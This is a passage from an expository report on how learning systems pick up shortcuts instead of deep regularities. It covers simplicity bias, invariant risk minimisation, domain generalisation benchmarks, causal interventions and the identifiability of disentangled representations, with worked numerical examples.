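A preference for short descriptions would not explain this. The seven-slab rule requires six cuts instead of one, which adds about 100 bits if each cut takes 20 bits to specify. The simple feature gives no information about the labels of 10% of the examples, so with 10,000 examples, a description based on it would have to list about 1,000 labels separately, at one bit each. The two-part code is therefore shorter with the slab rule. The networks used a feature that was easier to learn, even though it gave a longer description of the data.

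Shah and colleagues designed these datasets to contain a simple feature, and they only conjectured that spurious features in real data are usually simple. They also proved that simplicity bias occurs in a network with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the problem. Morwani, Batra and colleagues later defined the bias rigorously for such networks and showed that it occurs in them (*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, 2023).

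In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They generated data in which a core feature was right 90% of the time. When a shortcut was right 85% of the time but amplified in the input to 64 times the core feature's strength, networks relied on it more than the statistically best classifier would. This excess reliance was greater in deeper networks and small in networks without nonlinear units.

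For a simplified network with one layer of ReLU units, a common nonlinear type, they derived how the two quantities trade off. The network relies more on feature 1 than on feature 2 if a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂. Here a is a feature's strength in the input, and μ is the distance between the average example of a class and the boundary, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 70% of the time has a μ of 0.52. The network therefore relies more on the less predictive feature if that feature is more than about 2.4 times as strong. The derivation uses several approximations, and the difference appears only in the ninth derivative of their measure of reliance, so the result is more reliable for the direction of the bias than for its size.

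In pictures, a feature's availability depends partly on its size. Hermann and colleagues found that an image network preferred the larger of two coloured shapes even when its colour was less predictive. When they trained networks to distinguish land birds from water birds, shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on pictures where the background was misleading. The effect of size would help explain why a network relies on the pasture, which usually fills more of the picture than the cow. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes measures of predictivity and availability for realistic datasets, with availability based on how quickly a network learns a feature.

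### Structure for an observer with limited time

How easily a learner can find a regularity also depends on its computing power, which Kolmogorov complexity ignores. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) therefore adds a time limit to the two-part code. It considers only programs P that can calculate the probability of the data X, and generate similar data, within a time T. The best program, P*, minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)], the program's length plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data with it. The length of P* is the "epiplexity" of the data, the amount of structure that an observer can extract in time T. The other term, the time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to that observer.

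The time limit rules out models such as the collection of everything that short programs print, because compiling it would take far too long. The limit also changes what counts as random. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that expands a short key into a long sequence that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. The sequence has low Kolmogorov complexity, but Finzi and colleagues proved that for a fast observer it has nearly the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity.

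They tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on or off at each step according to their own state and that of their two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so eight bits can specify any of them. The researchers trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. The models quickly learned rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, and made no progress on rule 30, whose output was effectively random to them. They improved slowly on rule 54 and learned a lot of structure. Equally short rules can therefore produce data with very different amounts of structure for the same observer.

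Under rule 54, small patterns travel along the row and collide. A model that lacks the time to simulate every step can still make predictions by learning how these patterns behave, which takes a longer program than the rule itself. With enough computing power, a model that worked through the steps one by one became the better choice, and the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly. The model had probably found the short rule. That rule is presumably the deeper regularity, since it applies after any number of steps, but the patterns were more useful with less computing power.

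Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats, one giving the moves before the final position and the other giving the position first. The position-first format is harder because the model has to work out the moves from the position, and it had higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, models trained on this format solved chess puzzles about as well as the others and were much better at judging who was ahead. With little computing power, the difference in epiplexity disappeared, probably because the models learned only surface statistics that both formats share. Superficial statistics may therefore be the best a learner can find when computing power is limited.

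However, epiplexity measures how much structure a model acquires, not whether that structure will be relevant elsewhere, and Finzi and colleagues stress that a high value does not guarantee success on any particular new task. In *Quantifying relevance in learning and inference*, Marsili and Roudi (2022) propose a different measure that also uses only the data, based on how much the frequencies of different outcomes vary. They point out that if people photograph dogs outdoors more often than they do cats, the background is a relevant feature for a network. We can use such measures to find that a collection of photographs contains a lot to learn, but this includes accidental regularities, such as the pasture behind the cows.

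### When the shorter rule is the deeper one

We can apply the two-part code to the cows. Suppose, for illustration, that a program needs 100 bits to recognise grass and 10,000 bits to recognise a cow's outline. We must also record each rule's mistakes. If a rule is wrong in a fraction e of the photographs, this takes about −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits per photograph.

| Photographs | Mistakes by grass rule | Mistakes by outline rule | Shorter total description |
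|---|---|---|---|
| Cues always agree | none | none | grass, for any number of photographs |
| One country | 10% (0.47 bits each) | 15% (0.61 bits each) | grass, for any number of photographs |
| Two countries combined | 30% (0.88 bits each) | 15% (0.61 bits each) | outline, above about 36,500 photographs |

The second and third rows use the figures from earlier in the report, where grass is no guide to the animal in the other country. A preference for simplicity selects the outline only if grass fails often enough, and there are enough photographs, to make up for the extra length of the outline rule. Even then, with enough photographs, the still longer rule that uses the fences to choose between grass and outline can win because it makes fewer mistakes than the outline alone. That rule still relies on grass in the first country.

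A preference for simplicity is more likely to single out the deep regularity when one short law covers many different phenomena. Newton's law of gravitation applies to falling stones, tides and planets. Without it, a description of all three would need a separate rule for each and would be much longer. However, a network can predict orbits well without finding the law.

The figures of 100 and 10,000 bits also depend on using a language whose basic terms describe the colours of pixels. If the language had a basic term for the outlines of animals, the outline rule might take only 50 bits. A preference for simplicity could then find the deeper regularity from photographs in which the two cues always agree, but only because the language already contains part of an ontology of animals. In the single country, the grass rule would still overtake the outline rule after a few hundred photographs.

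## Can changes of setting, or interventions, reveal the deep regularity?

Photographs sorted by country might show whether grass or outline is the deeper clue, if the reliability of grass varies between countries and that of the outline does not. The same photographs shuffled together would not show this. The approach assumes that a relation produced by a stable mechanism stays the same wherever the mechanism operates, while an accidental relation varies with the circumstances.

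Arjovsky and colleagues find the same reasoning in physics, where an equation that describes both a falling apple and the planets probably holds in many other places. They treat invariance as more basic than a causal diagram, partly because of laws such as PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without making any of them the cause of the others.

### Searching for what stays the same

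In 2016 the statisticians Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen turned this idea into a method called invariant causal prediction. It assumes that the settings differ because of interventions on some of the variables, but that no intervention changes the mechanism that produces the target from its direct causes. For every subset of the variables, the method fits a regression in each setting and checks whether the leftover errors have the same distribution in all settings. A variable counts as a cause only if it belongs to every subset that passes.

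The number of subsets doubles with each added variable, so 20 variables give about a million. A photograph has hundreds of thousands of pixels. Pixels are also the wrong kind of variable, since causal relations hold between the things photographed. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), in which a network learns features from the pixels and looks for invariance among those features.

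They explain the aim with a small example, which we can illustrate with a river. Let X₁ be the rainfall upstream, Y the river's level and X₂ the reading on a gauge, all in suitable units. Rainfall has variance s, the level equals the rainfall plus noise of variance s, and the reading equals the level plus noise of variance 1. The task is to predict the level.

Rainfall differs from the level by an error of variance s, and the gauge by an error of variance 1. The best combination weights each clue by the inverse of its error variance, which is 1/s for rainfall and 1 for the gauge. Dividing by their sum gives weights of 1/(1+s) for rainfall and s/(1+s) for the gauge. The table compares settings with s = 10 and s = 20.

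| Clues used | Weights when s = 10 | Weights when s = 20 | Average squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| Gauge | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 and 0.976 |
| Rainfall and gauge | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.909 and 0.952 |

Only the rainfall rule has the same weight in both settings, and it is the rule that uses the cause of the river's level. It is much less accurate than the others as long as the gauge works. But if the gauge jams at a reading of one million, the rule that uses both clues will be wrong by more than 900,000, while the rainfall rule is unaffected. Someone who is sure the gauge will never jam is better off using it.

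Invariant causal prediction would reject even the rainfall rule here, because the variance of its errors changes from 10 to 20. IRM requires only that the best prediction rule stay the same. Let Φ be a function that turns an input into features, w a classifier that uses those features, and Rᵉ the average error in setting e. IRM chooses Φ and w to minimise the sum of Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over the settings, on condition that w is the best classifier for those features in each setting separately. It has to minimise error as well because a rule can be invariant but useless, such as one that always predicts the average river level.

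This condition is hard to enforce exactly, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty instead. They multiply the network's output Φ(x) by a number w and calculate how fast the error in each setting changes as w moves away from 1. If the output already suits the setting, the slope is zero. The network minimises the sum over settings of

Rᵉ(Φ) + λ·(slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²,

where λ determines how much invariance counts relative to accuracy.

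In the river example, the slope for a prediction of a·X₁ + b·X₂ is zero when s(a + 2b − a² − 2ab − 2b²) = b². This can hold for both s = 10 and s = 20 only if b = 0, and then a must be 1 or 0. Two settings are therefore enough to rule out using the gauge. The error term rules out a = 0, which ignores both clues.

### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on images of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 another, then reversed a random quarter of the labels, so no rule based on shape could be right more than 75% of the time. They coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label for 80% of the digits in one training setting and 90% in the other, but for only 10% in the test setting.

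| Method | Accuracy in training settings | Accuracy in test setting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation) reduces the average error on the pooled pictures, so the network relied on colour. With IRM, the difference between 80% and 90% was enough for the network to rely mainly on shape, although nobody had told it that colour was misleading. This is good evidence that a learner can sometimes find the deeper feature without an ontology of digits and colours. However, the researchers had built the data with an exactly constant relation between shape and label, and with only one misleading feature.

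Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that IRM's results also depend on what the researcher knows. Researchers have to choose λ and other details of training, usually by comparing the accuracy of several trained networks on held-out pictures. When the held-out pictures came from the training settings, IRM scored 51.8% on the coloured digits and ordinary training 52.0%. When they came from the test setting, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%. (These are averages over three rounds, each with a different setting as the test.) The first result is what we would expect, since colour works well in the training settings and choosing by accuracy there favours networks that use it, so a researcher already needs some evidence that colour will fail to choose a network that ignores it.

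### Too few settings

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed what IRM can guarantee with unlimited data from each setting. Their model has invariant features, whose relation to the label is the same in every setting, and environmental features, whose relation to the label varies between settings. When the input is a linear mixture of these features, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor if there are more settings than environmental features. If there are no more settings than environmental features, a predictor that uses environmental features typically satisfies IRM's condition and makes fewer training errors than the best invariant predictor, so IRM selects it.

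Two unstable features can look invariant in combination because their changes cancel. Suppose that cows usually stand on grass under clouds, and camels on sand under clear skies. In one country, the ground indicates the right animal in 90% of pictures and the sky in 80%. In another, the ground is right in 80% and the sky in 90%. If the two clues are wrong independently of each other, then in both countries both clues are right in 72% of pictures, only one is right in 26%, and neither is right in 2%. A classifier that counts how many of the two clues indicate a cow therefore appears to use an invariant feature. In a third country, where cows stand on sunny beaches, it will usually be wrong.

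Three suitably different countries would expose this trick, but photographs may contain thousands of background features and so may require many more countries. Arjovsky and colleagues had earlier proved a guarantee that also required many settings, but two were often enough in their experiments, and they hoped this would be common.

The result for nonlinear mixtures is more discouraging. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only the invariant features on inputs close to those in the training settings, and all the features elsewhere. On the training data, it is almost indistinguishable from the ideal invariant predictor, and IRM's penalty for it is tiny. Far enough from the training settings, it behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor, and if the correlations there are reversed, it can be wrong almost every time. They prove that such a predictor exists and that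 the penalty does not exclude it, but not that training would find it. Collecting training settings that cover nearly all possible circumstances could avoid the problem, but then ordinary training should work about as well.

Finding an invariant relation may also take too much computation. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that deciding whether two settings share any non-trivial invariant predictor is NP-hard, even when all the relations are linear. So unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can solve every case. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs cases in which an exhaustive search could find the invariant direction from a moderate amount of data, but no fast algorithm could, assuming that a certain problem of finding sparse patterns is hard.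 Both results are about worst cases, and both papers also describe conditions under which efficient methods work.

Zhou and colleagues also studied how much the settings need to differ. In one of their models, the total number of examples required is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures how far the spurious features shift between settings. Doubling the shift reduces the required number to a quarter, while spreading the same number of examples over more settings makes no difference. They conclude that a few diverse settings can be more useful than many similar ones. But they also assume that every combination of spurious features shifts noticeably, which is possible only if there are more settings than spurious features. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same condition.

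### Do the benchmarks test the right thing?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with eight other methods, including IRM, on seven image datasets. They trained 45,900 networks, using the same architectures and tuning procedure for every method. When they chose networks by accuracy in the training settings, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy in new settings, IRM 66.0%, and the best method 67.2%. On the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues, IRM scored 47.9% and ordinary training 47.2%, a difference within the margin of uncertainty.

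Earlier papers had reported much larger gains from special methods. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), the comparison showed that these gains came mostly from inconsistent evaluation rather than better algorithms. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that ordinary training did so well because of larger networks, careful tuning and data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of each picture). They describe augmentation as a way of removing features. For instance, randomly changing the colours of the training pictures makes colour less useful to a network, but someone has to decide that colour should not matter.

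In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most of these benchmarks cannot support the conclusion that spurious correlations seldom do much harm in practice. On many of them, accuracy in the new setting rises with accuracy in the original one, as Miller, Taori and colleagues found. If relying on a spurious feature raised accuracy in the original setting and lowered it in the new one, we would expect the opposite pattern. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a change of setting reveals reliance on such features, and prove that the usual pattern disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading image collections they audited still showed the pattern.

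*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen et al.) describes one kind of reliable test, in which the non-causal correlations are reversed or much weaker in the new setting. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example. In one collection of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A network that relies on the tube will do well on similar X-rays but miss untreated patients. X-rays of untreated patients would expose this fault, but X-rays from another hospital with the same practices would not.

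This criticism seems right about what the benchmarks measure, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training fails in practice, because keeping only tests in which relying on the shortcut does harm guarantees that we will find harm. The MIT team found that averages over a whole test set can also hide such harm (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

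Recent models make such tests even harder to interpret. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that training sets gathered from the whole web cover so many image styles that they may already include the supposedly new settings. A model that classifies sketches well may have learned a deeper feature or may simply have trained on sketches.

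Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that every method depends on assuming some kind of invariance between the training settings and new ones, and that nobody can test this assumption in advance. For example, a relation that held in ten hospitals may still fail in an eleventh. They compared the assumption to a scientific theory like Newton's, which experiments have failed to refute but could never prove.

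### When nobody recorded the settings

All these methods need to know which setting each example came from. Most large collections have lost that information, so ideally a learner would recover the settings from the examples themselves. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that a learner cannot do this without further information or assumptions.

A small example shows why. Take two settings with equal numbers of examples and two labels that are equally common. In World 1, feature A matches the label 80% of the time in both settings, while feature B matches it 90% of the time in the first and 70% in the second. In World 2, the features swap roles. If the two features err independently, 100 examples from each setting, and 100 from an equal mixture of the two, contain on average:

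| | Both match | Only A matches | Only B matches | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1, first setting | 72 | 8 | 18 | 2 |
| World 1, second setting | 56 | 24 | 14 | 6 |
| World 1, mixture | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| World 2, first setting | 72 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| World 2, second setting | 56 | 14 | 24 | 6 |
| World 2, mixture | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

If the settings are recorded, a learner can identify A as the invariant feature in World 1 and B as the invariant feature in World 2. The mixtures are identical, so a learner cannot determine from mixed data which world it is in, however much data it has, and if it always chooses A, it will be wrong in World 2.

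The theorem extends this to every mixture that meets its assumptions. Let X_v be the invariant features and X_s the spurious ones, and suppose the mixed data have the distribution P(X, Y), where the joint probability of X_s and Y is not zero. Then another division into invariant features X′_v and spurious features X′_s generates exactly the same P(X, Y), but X′_v differs from X_v and includes something from X_s. So for every causal account in which a feature is spurious, another account fits the mixed data equally well and treats that feature, at least in part, as invariant.

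Lin and colleagues then asked what extra information would be enough. They suppose that each example comes with some additional variable Z, such as the time or place at which someone took the picture. A function ρ uses Z to divide the examples into groups. Let H(Y | X) be the average uncertainty about the label that remains once we know X, measured in bits. Their method can identify the invariant features under two conditions:

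1. H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every ρ. Once we know the invariant features, no grouping based on Z provides further information about the label.
2. For each spurious feature X_s, some ρ makes H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) greater than a fixed positive number. Some grouping must reveal that the feature's relation to the label varies.

In World 1, let Z be the setting. Feature A leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty whether or not we know the setting. Feature B leaves 0.722 bits when we don't know the setting but an average of 0.675 when we do, so grouping by setting exposes it. Z therefore meets both conditions. Under some technical assumptions, such as a sufficiently flexible classifier, these conditions are necessary and sufficient for the method to work.

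The second condition fails for correlations that are the same in every group, such as the one between open umbrellas and rain. The first condition fails if we group examples too freely. We could put every example in which A matches the label into one group and the rest into another. A would then always be right in one group and never in the other, and would look like the least stable feature of all. We could make any feature look unstable this way. The grouping must therefore be based on something other than the inputs and labels, and Z must not be a direct cause or effect of the label.

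In the experiments, accuracy depended heavily on the choice of Z. In one, a model trained on satellite data from outside Africa had to identify types of land cover, such as grassland, in Africa. With ordinary training, it was 58.3% accurate. The new method reached 66.1% with latitude and longitude as Z, but only 62.5% with climate variables, which indicate what grows in a place and so violate the first condition. In another, the task was to recognise smiling faces in photographs where smiling was correlated with gender. Accuracy in the worst test setting rose from 47.6% with one additional annotation, such as whether the person looked young, to 67.3% with seven. IRM, which received the gender labels, reached 75.0%.

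A learner can thus use the date or place of a picture without any theory of land cover or faces. But whoever supplies these variables has to judge whether they are suitable, which requires some causal knowledge of the subject.

### Guessing the settings

Some methods infer the settings from data that mixes them without labels. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), which Elliot Creager, Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and Richard Zemel introduced in 2021, first trains an ordinary model. It then searches for the grouping of the examples across which that model most violates invariance, and applies invariant learning to those groups. This works if the first model relies mainly on the spurious feature. Heterogeneous risk minimisation alternates between grouping the examples and learning invariant features, and assumes that spurious features differ more between groups than causal ones do.

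Lin and colleagues tested EIIL on two versions of the coloured digits. In the first, as in the original experiment, shape was invariant and colour was spurious. In the second, these roles were reversed. Colour matched the label 85% of the time in both training settings, while shape matched it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. In the test setting of each version, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

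| Method | Test accuracy when shape is invariant | Test accuracy when colour is invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, settings inferred | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, settings given | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL discarded colour in both versions because ordinary training had used it. It did as well as IRM in the first version, but in the second, colour was the feature to keep. Its first result therefore doesn't show that it had discovered that shape was the deeper feature. EIIL's assumption about what shortcuts are like may often be reasonable, since Shah and colleagues found that networks tend to prefer simple features, and the spurious features in photographs may usually be simple. But the learner's answer depends on that assumption, and it will discard the simplest feature even when that feature is also the deepest.

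Wang and Jordan (2024), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, need only one dataset. They instead assume that people labeled the pictures by looking at them, so the picture causes the label and no hidden factor influences both. A feature is then non-spurious if its presence is enough to produce the label. A dog's face is enough to make an annotator write "dog", but grass is not. In tests on images and text, their method was better than standard methods at finding non-spurious features.

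This does not contradict the theorem of Lin and colleagues, because the account of how the labels arose is additional information. That account is fairly modest background knowledge and requires no list of animals. But if dogs and grass always appear together in the photographs, knowing that pictures cause labels does not reveal whether the annotators responded to the dog or the grass.

### Two lamps

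A learner that can act can collect the missing photographs itself. Suppose a machine has two lamps, A and B. Each is on half the time, and they match 80% of the time. At least three arrangements could produce this pattern: A controls B imperfectly, B controls A imperfectly, or a hidden switch controls both imperfectly. Under any of these arrangements, someone who only watches the lamps will see both on 40% of the time, both off 40%, and each of the other two combinations 10%.

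An intervention replaces one of the mechanisms. When we force lamp A on, lamp B will be on 80% of the time if A controls B, and 50% of the time in the other two arrangements. If B does not respond, we can tell those two apart by forcing B on and watching A. The model of Rosenfeld and colleagues has the same ambiguity. They describe the label as the cause of the invariant features, but note that the data would fit the opposite direction equally well.

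The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about a system into three levels: what we observe, what would happen if we intervened, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard proved that complete answers at one level almost never determine all the answers at the next, a result called the causal hierarchy theorem. Here "almost never" means that the exceptions, causal models whose probabilities take very special values, have zero probability of being picked at random.

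The lamps illustrate the step from the first level to the second. For the step from the second to the third, suppose that half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may make no difference to anyone, or it may cure half the patients and prevent the other half from recovering on their own. A trial of any size would give the same result in both cases. But a patient who took the drug and recovered would also have recovered without it in the first case, and would not have in the second.

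Classifiers mostly need the second level, because a deep regularity is one that would survive changes of circumstance. The theorem implies that observation can answer a second-level question only with the help of assumptions, and researchers often have good ones. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) returns to the coloured digits with a diagram specifying that the mechanism that produces the colour may change in a new setting. With that information, its algorithm can find the theoretically best classifier, but the information came from a person who already knew that colour might be unreliable.

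### What acting adds

In the earlier example with two ground colours and two animal shapes, four rules fitted the training data. An agent could eliminate all but one by leading a cow onto sand and a camel onto grass and asking someone to label the pictures. A passive learner might never see those combinations. By choosing at random which animals to move, the agent also ensures that no hidden factor, such as the climate, determines both the animal and the ground in its experiment.

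Experiments widen the range of circumstances in which a learner has tested a relation, but the learner still has to generalise beyond that range. Some circumstances can't be tested now. For example, nobody can check the colour of an emerald in 2041 before that year arrives, or switch off the Sun to see which classifiers still work.

Which features survive intervention also depends on what the learner is predicting. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, in their framework, a predictor stays invariant under every permitted intervention only if it uses just the direct causes of its target. If the target is the animal's species, the outline is an effect of the species, and strapping a hump to a cow breaks the relation between them, as Buckner's test of causal power would suggest. If the target is the word an annotator writes after looking at the picture, the outline is a cause, and the hump may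 well change the word. Arjovsky and colleagues present both views of image labels in an imaginary conversation between two students and do not settle which is right. For a cow classifier, it seems more sensible not to require invariance under every intervention, because cows change fields far more often than anyone disguises their shape.

An agent also has to assume that its action changed only what it meant to change. Leading a cow onto a beach changes the light and the cow's posture as well as the ground. If a classifier then fails, any of these changes might be the cause. The agent can vary them separately in later experiments, but only if it already distinguishes them.

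The choice of variables can determine whether an experiment has a definite result. Total cholesterol is mainly the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol, which have different relations to heart disease. Raising total cholesterol by ten points can therefore mean several interventions with different effects, and two careful laboratories could get opposite results. Wang and Jordan note the same problem in pictures, where one can remove the feature "dog face" by erasing the dog or by turning its head away. They therefore have to define an intervention on a feature as a random choice among all the pixel changes that would have the desired effect.

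An agent that receives only pixels can change any of them, but to move the animal without changing the ground, it first needs a way to recover "animal" and "ground" from the picture as separate variables.

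## Can unlabelled data reveal the categories behind them?

Researchers usually assume that a few hidden factors, such as the kind of animal, its size and the colour of the ground, vary from picture to picture, and that a fixed process turns their values into pixels. A network computes a list of numbers, called a representation, from each picture. The representation is disentangled if each factor has its own number, so that changing the colour of the ground changes only one number. A network that learned such a representation from unlabelled pictures would have found "animal" and "ground" by itself.

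Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that it is impossible in general to recover the categories behind unlabelled pictures if the process that makes the pictures is nonlinear. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a similar result for disentanglement.

### Rotating the factors

Suppose that pictures depend on just two factors, the size of the animal, z₁, and the brightness of the ground, z₂. They are independent, and each has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. We can define two new factors by rotating the old ones through 45 degrees:

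u = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

The factors u and v both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Rotated Gaussian factors with zero covariance are independent, so u and v have the same joint distribution as z₁ and z₂. If the true process draws the picture G(z₁, z₂), another process could start from u and v, undo the rotation, and draw G((u + v)/√2, (v − u)/√2). It would produce the same pictures equally often, even though raising u by 1 makes the animal larger by 0.71 and the ground darker by 0.71. We therefore can't tell which pair of factors is real from photographs alone, however many we have.

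The factor u resembles "grue", because someone who grew up using u and v would regard size as the odd mixture, (u + v)/√2.

Simple rotation works only for Gaussian factors. For others, such as factors spread evenly over a range, we can stretch each one into a Gaussian, rotate the pair and then reverse the stretching. Locatello and colleagues proved that any two or more independent factors with a probability density have infinitely many such substitutes, in which every new factor depends on every old one. Independence therefore does not generally identify the true factors, though it is enough when the process that generates the data is linear and the factors are not Gaussian. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures may have some structure that favours the right factors, but a learner would need a bias that matches that structure.

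Psychologists face a similar difficulty in factor analysis, which explains scores on many tests by a few hidden traits, called factors. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt, who in 1984 criticised investigators for naming factors and then implying that they have "a reality of their own".

### Twelve thousand models

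Locatello and colleagues also tested whether existing methods find the right factors in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images, such as geometric shapes and model cars, for which they knew the true factors. All six methods were versions of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Each added a penalty meant to make the numbers vary independently. The researchers tried six strengths of each penalty and 50 random seeds for each strength.

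The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. Some models did well, but the researchers could not pick them out without knowing the true factors, because quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, were not a reliable guide. Settings that had worked on one set of images did at least as well as a random choice on another set only 59.3% of the time, and 54.9% when the researchers also scored disentanglement differently.

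The models were small and the images artificial, so the percentages may not apply to current networks. The difficulty of choosing a model is more general, because even if a network happens to separate the animal from the ground, someone who already has those categories must recognise that it has.

### What restores the true factors

One remedy is to record something else about each picture, such as the season. Suppose that the brightness of the ground has a variance of 1 in summer and 4 in winter, while the variance of the animals' size is always 1. In winter, u and v then have a covariance of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 and a correlation of −0.6. A learner that assumes the true factors are independent in every season can therefore reject u and v, along with every other rotation except those that only swap the factors or reverse their signs.

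*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) proved a general version of this result. The additional variable can be a time, a class label or an earlier observation. The factors must be independent of one another once we know this variable's value, and the variable must change their distributions in enough different ways. Under some further conditions, a learner can then recover the factors, except for their order and the scale on which it measures each one.

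The independence assumption fails in the case that matters most here. If most cows in every country stand on grass, the animal and the ground are still correlated after we know the country. Using the label "cow" as the additional variable might remove that correlation, but then the category comes from people rather than from the unlabelled data.

Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, do not require the underlying factors to be independent. Their learner gets two views of each scene. The "content" is the same in both views, while the "style" may change. Content may influence style, as the kind of animal influences where farmers keep it. The learner is trained to find a representation that is the same for both views but still distinguishes different scenes. The researchers proved that, under certain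 conditions, this representation captures all the content and none of the style, though it does not divide the content into separate factors.

Engineers usually make the second view by cropping, flipping or recolouring the first. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that choosing these changes is arguably a weak form of supervision. If none of the changes replaces the meadow, the meadow counts as content along with the cow.

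If pairs of views come from video rather than from an engineer's choices, whoever sets up the camera still determines which category the learner finds. When a camera follows a cow from a meadow onto a beach, the views share the cow. But successive pictures from a fixed wildlife camera share the background while the animals come and go, so the learner would treat the background as content. The theorem applies equally to both cases.

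Interventions can also help. If someone spreads pale sand on the ground, the distribution of z₂ changes and that of z₁ does not, whereas those of u and v both change. A learner built on the assumption that each intervention affects only one factor will therefore select z₁ and z₂. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) analyses measurements of cells under the related assumption that a change of conditions alters only a few mechanisms. The assumption is reasonable when we know what the intervention did. But if a farmer always moved larger animals to darker ground, the same assumption would lead the learner to select u.

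Wang and Jordan assume that each factor has a limited range of possible values, which does not depend on the other factors. This condition requires no additional variables or pairs. Two such factors fill a rectangle when plotted against each other. Rotating a square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond, in which the range of one factor depends on the value of the other, so a learner can detect the rotation.

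This condition is not sufficient for every nonlinear process, because the substitutes that Locatello and colleagues constructed can fill the same square as the original factors, so Wang and Jordan's proof relies on further conditions. The condition is still useful because it allows animal and ground to be correlated, as long as every combination sometimes occurs. It fails if no cow ever stands on sand, because one corner of the rectangle is then empty.

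### Categories from shared properties

A more hopeful line of research starts from the fact that properties cluster. Things with feathers tend to have beaks, and things with bark tend to have leaves. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) showed in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* how a very simple network can learn categories from such clusters without being given their names.

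Their network receives an item, such as a canary, and learns to predict its properties. It has two layers of adjustable weights and no nonlinear units, so the researchers could solve the equations of learning exactly. The solution depends on the singular value decomposition of the table of items and properties, which splits it into patterns of items that share properties. Each pattern has a strength s, and the network learns it in a time roughly proportional to 1/s.

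For example, suppose the network learns about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, only the animals move, only the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. The pattern that separates animals from plants has a strength of √3, or about 1.73, while the patterns that separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose each have a strength of 1. The network learns the difference between animals and plants in roughly 60% of the time it needs for the finer distinctions. Children also generally learn broad distinctions before fine ones.

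This learner did find a category that nobody gave it, but the researchers had already divided the world into items and chosen which properties to list. If they had listed many properties of pictures taken in meadows, such as green pixels and wild flowers, "in a meadow" would be a strong pattern too. Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem raised the same problem.

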